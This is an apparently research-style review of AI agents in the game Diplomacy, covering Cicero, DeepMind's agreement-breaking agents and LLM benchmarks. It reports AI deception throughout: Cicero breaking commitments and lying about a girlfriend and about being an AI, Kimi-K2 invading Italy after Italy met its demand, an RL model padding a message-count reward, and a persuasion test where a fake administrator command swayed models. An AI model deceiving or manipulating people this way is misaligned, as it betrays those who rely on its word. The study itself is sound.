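| People to people | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

Per message, people broke their word about twice as often as Cicero. But Cicero wrote about 205 messages per game and a person only about 107, so their totals per game were nearly the same, at 1.3 apparent broken commitments for Cicero and 1.4 for a person. The lower rate per message is a reason to put more trust in any single sentence from Cicero, but not to expect fewer broken promises over a whole game. The people in these games also tended to lose ground, which left them with fewer units to make promises about.

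The software was also unreliable. Experts checked 4,792 messages, of which it had flagged 39. They judged 20 of those deceptive, along with eight that it had missed. The software can't detect a false offer of alliance that names no move, and it counts every change of plan as a broken commitment. Human players also break promises that they apparently meant. One person playing France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked the message as true, and then moved into Burgundy.

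The labels also show how often people lied to Cicero. Human players marked 318 of their 7,395 messages as lies, or 4.3%, close to the 4.9% in the games that Peskov and colleagues collected. Of the 318 lies, 273 went to Cicero and 45 to other people. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6% of all human messages, but people wrote more than twice as often to Cicero as to one another. As shares of the messages sent to each kind of recipient, the rates are about 5.3% and 2.0%, so people still lied to Cicero considerably more often. The researchers suggest that people did so because they believed Cicero wouldn't hold a grudge.

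This assumes that players could tell who was a bot, and the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The researchers measured this with an F-score, which combines the share of bots that a player found with the share of the player's bot guesses that were right. The score averaged 0.58 after the first turn and 0.81 at the end of the game, or 0.77 for people facing Cicero for the first time. But because roughly two thirds of each person's opponents were bots, a player who labeled every opponent a bot would also have scored about 0.8, if the score treats bots as the thing to find. In the survey, 29% agreed that they could identify all the AIs. Returning players did better than newcomers, so experience probably helped.

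Cicero still won 20 of the 24 games, even though people were better at persuading others to make moves. Cicero and the human players each tried this in about 8% of their messages. The detection software was more reliable here, and about 81% of the successes it found were real.

The gap between Cicero's results and those of human players varied widely by power. People playing Austria averaged 1.0 supply centers at the end of the game and Cicero averaged 7.9, while for Italy the averages were 3.9 and 4.1. Some of this variation is luck, because there were so few games. But overall, the results agree with the simulated games, in which planning mattered far more than the content of messages. Cicero evidently did not need to persuade better or break promises more often than its opponents.

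### What broken agreements earn, and what restrains them

Cicero's success doesn't show that honesty is the best policy in Diplomacy. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022) studied the question with DeepMind agents that make formal agreements instead of conversing in English. The agents first learned from human games, then improved through reinforcement learning without communication. The researchers gave them two kinds of agreement for the coming turn. One is a peace treaty, under which neither side moves against the other's units or centers. The other fixes every order both sides will give.

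Agents that always kept such agreements won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that couldn't negotiate. But they were easy to exploit. A "simple deviator" signs an agreement and then chooses its move as if the agreement didn't exist. A "conditional deviator" assumes that its partner will keep the agreement, simulates the next turn for several of its own moves, and picks the one that benefits it most. Both did better than the agents that kept their agreements, and conditional deviators won two or three times as often.

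Neither program has a component for creating false beliefs. The simple deviator just ignores the deals it has agreed to, which is enough to benefit from a partner who keeps them. The conditional deviator resembles Cicero in the London example, where the planner predicts that a partner will rely on a deal and then looks for the best reply. But Cicero's forecast also allows for the partner breaking the deal, and Cicero needs some minimum gain before it makes a move that people would rarely make.

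Kramár and colleagues then tried two defenses. Some agents refused all further agreements with anyone who had broken one. Others, called sanctioning agents, also went after the offender. They chose the moves with the highest value of

$$V_i(s') - \alpha V_j(s')$$

where $s'$ is the position after the turn, $V_i$ is the agent's own estimated chance of winning, and $V_j$ is the offender's. With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in the experiments, hurting the offender mattered as much as helping oneself. Refusing to deal with offenders greatly reduced their advantage or eliminated it. When most players were sanctioning agents, the deviators won less often than they did.

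The researchers also built a deviator that could adapt. It kept all its agreements until a turn when the immediate gain from breaking one was large enough and the other players were too weak to retaliate. They tuned both thresholds for games against six sanctioning agents. The best version kept more than 99.7% of its agreements and typically broke its first one when about four fifths of the game was over. It won only 1% to 2% more often than the sanctioning agents. Experienced human players often behave similarly, staying loyal for most of the game and betraying an ally once near the end.

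An agent that sanctions an offender reduces its own chances in the game. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents is therefore not completely stable, because its members have some incentive to stop punishing or to start cheating. All the players in their study were programs that could check any agreement exactly against the next turn's orders, whereas people negotiating in English often disagree about what they promised.

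Retaliation restrains a player only if the player takes it into account, and Cicero's planner doesn't account for the later harm from lost trust. An angry human victim might therefore make Cicero lose the game without the risk making it more careful beforehand. Cicero also does little to punish dishonesty, which gives others less reason to be honest with it.

The higher rate of lies to Cicero in the 24 games fits this, but people broke slightly fewer commitments with Cicero than with one another. The measure of broken commitments is noisy, and people may also feel less guilty about lying to a machine.

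### Whether to call it deception

Park and colleagues define deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others" in pursuit of some result other than the truth. They chose a definition that doesn't depend on whether an AI system has beliefs or intentions, arguing that what matters for managing the risk is whether the system regularly behaves in ways that people would call deceptive in a human.

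There is a good case that Cicero was dishonest. It won partly by making agreements that other players relied on. It benefited when they left themselves open to attack, and its value filter favored silence or reassurance over warnings. A person who made sincere promises, reconsidered them every few seconds and never told anyone when they changed their mind would soon be known as dishonest. The people they misled would hardly care that each promise was sincere when made. If a program can do all of this and still meet the standard "does not intentionally lie", that standard is too weak for a program that negotiates on someone's behalf.

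On the other side, Park and colleagues' definition requires a systematic pattern, but their evidence consists of selected cases, and they don't report how many agreements Cicero kept. In the later games, Cicero broke about as many commitments as a human player, and fewer per message. They call Cicero an "expert liar", but that claim would need evidence that it lied more or better than the people it learned from, and the available counts don't support this.

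Their broader thesis is that AI systems have learned to deceive because training rewarded it. This fits Pluribus, a poker program they also describe, which learned to bluff because bluffing won chips in training. But Cicero's self-play rewarded good moves in games that contained no messages. Its language model learned to predict what people wrote, and was never rewarded for a message that won a supply center. Whatever Cicero did to mislead people came from imitation, from the planner's ability to change course, and from a filter that its developers designed by hand.

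The best fix depends on why Cicero breaks promises. Park and colleagues recommend that developers study cooperation in collaborative games instead of competitive ones, to avoid selecting for antisocial behavior. That would help with a system that learns deception from rewards. It would help less with a planner that can drop a promise whenever it finds a better move, because this can happen wherever interests diverge even a little. A more direct remedy would be to penalize the planner for breaking its earlier promises, or to have it notify the other player when the plan changes. Cicero has neither feature, and either would presumably lower its score.

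Diplomacy players accept that agreements aren't binding, so one can also fairly argue that Cicero wronged nobody by attacking England and Russia. That defense doesn't cover lying about a girlfriend or hiding that it was an AI, because the people in the league had agreed to be deceived about armies and fleets, but not about whom they were talking to.

Meta's result shows that a program can play Diplomacy well while describing its current plans mostly accurately. This accuracy may have won Cicero some allies. But Brown and colleagues did not publish a comparison with a version that was free to lie about its moves, so it is unknown whether Cicero's limited honesty helped it or was a disadvantage that its good tactics made up for.

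## Whether general language models can play without a separate planner

Cicero's language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, and a separate planner worked out the strategy. Much larger general models can now write out an analysis of a position before choosing their orders. If that analysis is good enough, one model could both negotiate and plan, without search, a value function or records of human Diplomacy games.

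Researchers have prompted general language models to play Diplomacy, given them a memory of past games, and trained them further. Nearly all the evidence comes from games between programs. There appears to be no published test of a general language model against people in full-press Diplomacy, or of any 2026 model against the complete Cicero.

### Richelieu

*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that uses GPT-4 for both talking and planning. On each turn, the model writes down who its allies and enemies are and what they probably want, and sets sub-goals, such as containing a player who is growing too strong. It revises these sub-goals after looking up similar situations from earlier games, along with ratings of how well the sub-goals chosen there worked out. It then negotiates and chooses orders. The agent collected these examples by playing against copies of itself,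 without retraining the model.

Richelieu therefore plans in words. It doesn't try out combinations of orders on a simulated board or calculate expected scores.

The researchers tested Richelieu against Cicero in games with negotiation, where Richelieu controlled three powers and Cicero four, or the reverse. When there were three Richelieus, each won 6.7% of games outright and each Cicero won 6.1%. The researchers typically ran 1,000 games per test, which would make this difference about one standard error. Richelieu's lead is clearer when the count also includes games in which nobody won but one player finished with the most centers. By that measure, each Richelieu came first in 15.0% of games and each Cicero in 13.1%.

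GPT-4 without these additions won 0.4% of its games and lost 94.6%. Adding a written assessment of the other players raised the win rate to 0.7%, and adding sub-goals raised it to 3.3%, the largest single improvement. The negotiation steps, the memory and self-play together raised it to 6.7%. So GPT-4 could compete with Cicero only when the researchers made it plan explicitly.

The games may also have favored Richelieu, because Cicero predicts what human-like players will do, and several of its opponents were copies of a program trained by playing against itself.

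### Unmodified models in a common test

In 2025 Every, a publisher and software company, staged AI Diplomacy, a series of public matches between language models. The project led to a separate company, Good Start Labs, which makes game-based training data for AI developers, according to Every's *Our New Incubation Raised $3.6 Million to Teach AIs to Play Games* (2025). Matches with a different model in every seat are a poor way to rank models, because each result depends heavily on which model plays which power.

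Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, ran a more controlled comparison. Several of them work at Good Start Labs, so they have an interest in showing that the game is a useful test. Their software describes the board to the model in text. For each region a player holds, it lists the units there, the neighboring regions, the nearest foreign units and the nearest centers to capture, with the shortest route to each. The model also receives recent orders, its own diary and its ratings of the other players on a scale from enemy to ally. After three rounds of messages, the model writes out its reasoning and then its orders, and the software doesn't search for better ones.

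Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter model. Games ended in 1925 at the latest. A player's score is its number of centers plus the year it survived to, apparently counted from 1900, and an early win earns one more point for every year left. Surviving to the end with six centers scores 31, and winning in 1920 with 18 centers scores 48.

| Model | Average score | Reported margin |
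|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 | ± 3.1 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 | ± 3.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 | ± 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.0 | ± 2.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.1 | ± 2.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 | ± 2.1 |
| Mistral-Small 3.2 | 31.1 | ± 1.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 29.4 | ± 1.0 |

Larger models generally did better, but the top models' margins of error overlap. o3's score implies that even it did not win every game against six much smaller models, since any outright win scores at least 43. Testing a model over all 20 games cost between $15 and $250.

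Between 6% and 14% of the models' orders were invalid, although the prompt listed legal moves. The list left out orders to support other players' units, so the models had to work those out themselves. If many of the invalid orders were of this kind, they would have hurt cooperation more than the overall rate suggests.

Prompt wording also made a large difference. Mistral-Small ordered 58.9% of its units to hold their place under the original prompts, but 24.1% under prompts that described holding as a wasted turn. With the most aggressive prompt, Devstral-Small won nine of ten games as France, up from three of ten. A low score on the benchmark, which used simpler prompts, may therefore understate what a model can do.

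Duffy and colleagues also ran the test without negotiation, and o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, compared with 0.65 points when the models could talk. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with other players made it less likely to attack them. But the lead changed by only about 2.5 points between the two settings, and the reported p-values imply a standard error of nearly 3 points for that change, so it could easily be due to chance.

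### Broken promises and persuasion

Duffy and colleagues tracked the promises that four models made as France, in eight games per model. GPT-4o, another language model, identified each promise and judged whether the next orders kept it. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. The rates depended heavily on the kind of promise:

| Model | To stay out of a conflict | Not to attack, or to protect | To join an attack | To support a unit |
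|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.4% | 18.9% | 59.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3 | 25.3% | 34.1% | 62.3% | 74.4% |
| Kimi-K2 | 29.9% | 49.3% | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| Mistral-Small | 23.2% | 28.7% | 78.1% | 76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models may have understood which promises would limit their freedom and broken those. A simpler explanation is that some promises are harder to keep than others. A player can stay out of a conflict by doing nothing, but supporting an ally takes a valid order that matches the ally's move. The judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so the rates of broken promises include both dishonesty and incompetence. Three runs of the judge at different settings agreed on 84% of a sample of messages, which shows some consistency but not that the judgments were right.

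These figures don't show that the models were less honest than Cicero, because Cicero's rate of 0.8% in games with people was a share of all its messages, many of which contained no promises.

Kimi-K2, playing France, threatened Italy with war unless it withdrew its armies from the border. Italy complied, but France invaded anyway in the spring of 1908, after writing in its private diary that its army in Tuscany was "positioned to threaten Italy". In another game, Kimi-K2 played Turkey against o3's Russia and gave up Constantinople for a ceasefire, although it could have defended the city. Russia kept attacking and eliminated Turkey. Duffy and colleagues suggest that Kimi-K2 adapts to the strength of its opponent, but the two games also differed in the power it played and its position on the board.

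Simpler games make it easier to separate dishonesty from poor play. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested nine leading models in one-round games with stated payoffs, where each player publicly announced a choice before making it. The models readily broke these promises when it served their interests. The games had no map that a model could misread, but they also had no later round in which a partner could retaliate.

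To study persuasion, Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which all six other players considered Turkey an enemy. Turkey had one turn of negotiations to improve its relations, using a persuasion method the researchers assigned. Lies and sincere apologies worked better than reasoned argument or appeals to fairness or empathy. A message posing as a command from an administrator worked about as often as the best of these methods, and shifted the other players' ratings of Turkey more than twice as far.

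Mistral-Small played all six targets, so stronger models may resist better. The weakness is similar to that of the imitation model that was misled by Russia's false thanks, and these models had no planner to limit the damage. But the experiment measured only stated attitudes, and a player may still attack Turkey after calling it a friend.

### DipLLM and planning in advance

Xu, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *DipLLM*, fine-tuned Llama 3, a general model with 8 billion parameters, to play no-press Diplomacy. Like DipNet, it chooses orders one unit at a time. If $o_d$ is the order for unit $d$ and $s$ is the position, the probability of a full action is

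$$\pi(o_1,\dots,o_D \mid s) = \prod_{d=1}^{D} \pi(o_d \mid s, o_1,\dots,o_{d-1})$$

The model therefore picks from a few dozen orders at a time, instead of from thousands or millions of combinations. Its training target comes from piKL, which gives each full action a weight based on its expected score $Q$ and its anchor probability $\tau$. The ideal probability of a single order is proportional to the total weight of all the ways to complete it:

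$$\pi^*(o_d \mid s, o_1,\dots,o_{d-1}) \propto \sum_{o_{d+1},\dots,o_D} \tau(o_1,\dots,o_D \mid s)^{\beta}\, e^{Q(s,\,o_1,\dots,o_D)}$$

Here $\beta$ sets the influence of the anchor. Suppose a French army in Belgium can attack Holland or hold, and another in Ruhr can support the attack or hold. In this invented example, the supported attack has a weight of 6, the unsupported attack 1, support without an attack 1, and holding with both armies 2. The attack has a probability of (6 + 1)/10, or 70%. Once the model has chosen the attack, support has a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. The product of the two probabilities is 60%, which equals the supported attack's share of the total weight.

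In a real position the sum has too many terms to compute, so Xu and colleagues approximated it. They had DipNet play games and ran piKL on the positions, with DipNet as the anchor. They then trained Llama 3 on the resulting orders, giving more weight to orders from actions to which piKL assigned high values.

DipLLM doesn't use a planner during the game, but a planner produced its training data. Xu and colleagues write that it needed 1.5% as much data as Cicero. They estimated the amount Cicero used from its computer chip use, because the Cicero paper doesn't give the number of games. The comparison also leaves out Llama 3's training text and the human games used to train DipNet.

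In a pool of five programs that played without search, DipLLM scored 23.0%, Cicero's policy 20.8% and DipNet 1.8%. DipLLM also scored more than an equal share against six copies of Cicero's policy with search added. It chose its moves in 10% to 20% of the time Cicero took.

These tests compare how well the programs choose moves, not how well they negotiate. No-press play also puts Cicero at a disadvantage, because it was trained for games in which players talk. Xu and colleagues did not test DipLLM against Diplodocus or against people.

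Search still helped DipLLM. In a small experiment, its score rose from 16.7% without search to 20.2% with ten rounds of search. The table's caption lists the opponent as Cicero, but the text lists it as DipNet. DipLLM scored 29.4% without search in another test against six DipNets, so the opponent here was probably Cicero.

### Learning from games with conversation

Another approach is to reward a general model directly for doing well in full-press games. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two such training runs with Qwen3-235B. The model earned one point for each center gained, lost one for each center lost, and received a smaller bonus for holding more centers than at the start. Training used no KL penalty and cost about $30,000.

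One run improved and the other stalled, apparently because its model never learned to use the command that ends a turn. Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL* reports a run of this kind in which the model played France against six copies of Grok 4 Fast. Its average number of centers rose from 3.93 to 4.87 over 25 updates. France starts with three centers and the games were short, so the gain is modest, and it was measured in the training games rather than in a separate test.

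The reward also included 0.02 points for each message sent while players were negotiating moves. Late in the successful run, the model sent more and more duplicate messages. It also wrote more duplicate diary entries, which earned no points.

Yan and colleagues also looked for signs that the model's habits changed during training. One hypothesis was that training changed its offers of pacts to players it was secretly planning to attack, but the evidence for this was far from significant. The lack of a clear trend in one run is weak evidence of what longer training would do. The reward counts centers and messages and has no penalty for breaking a promise.

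### How much of the planner's work reasoning can do

Developers now use reinforcement learning to train many models to reason step by step before answering. Two such models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, scored 16.3% and 14.6% in a no-press pool run by Xu and colleagues, while GPT-4o, which lacks this training, scored 3.7%. Reasoning also seems to help models keep track of a large army. In tests by Duffy and colleagues, most models gave more invalid orders as they gained units, but o3 gave hardly any more.

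DipLLM scored 60.7% in the same no-press pool, although it was probably far smaller than its rivals and did not use a long chain of reasoning. Training on a planner's output evidently helped more than general reasoning ability. In the benchmark with negotiation, Kimi-K2 and Llama 3.3, which were not trained to reason at length, scored within the error margins of o3. So by 2025 reasoning did part of the planner's work, but it did not match a search that calculates where each combination of orders leads.

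This may no longer hold for the strongest models of late 2026. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* ranks Gemini 3 Pro first with 60% and o3 second with 58%, but it gives little explanation of its scores and includes none of the 2026 flagship models. A useful experiment would have a current model play against people with and without a planning search.

A general model might also need human games to learn how Diplomacy players talk. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, had three models answer messages from 1,000 human negotiations and compared the models' tactics with the humans'. A small Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was the least human-like. The researchers suspect this is because of its focus on mathematics and code, but the most human-like model, Magistral, is also a reasoning model, though a larger one.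 Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages brought all three models closer to human habits. The researchers did not test whether this helped the models win.

### Losing the link between plan and message

Cicero's intents record the move it planned before writing each message, so a researcher can check its promises against its plans.

Duffy and colleagues' software reverses this order. The model negotiates first, then receives a prompt to record the moves it has agreed to and "whether you intend to fulfil them". If it records that it will break a promise, the promise may have been false when the model made it, or the model may have changed its plan while writing the summary.

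Written reasoning can still reveal things that Cicero's intents can't, such as whether an offer of friendship is sincere. Richelieu's instructions tell the model to consider whether it needs to deceive the other player, and a "yes" before a false promise would be direct evidence of a deliberate lie. But this evidence depends on the model reporting its reasoning accurately. It may leave out the consideration that decided its move, or write down one plan and then give different orders.

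Developers could restore much of the link between messages and planned moves without bringing back the search. They could require a general model to submit provisional orders before every message, store those orders, and reject any draft message that contradicts them. Like Cicero's filters, this check would cover only promises about moves, and the model could still change its orders after the last message.
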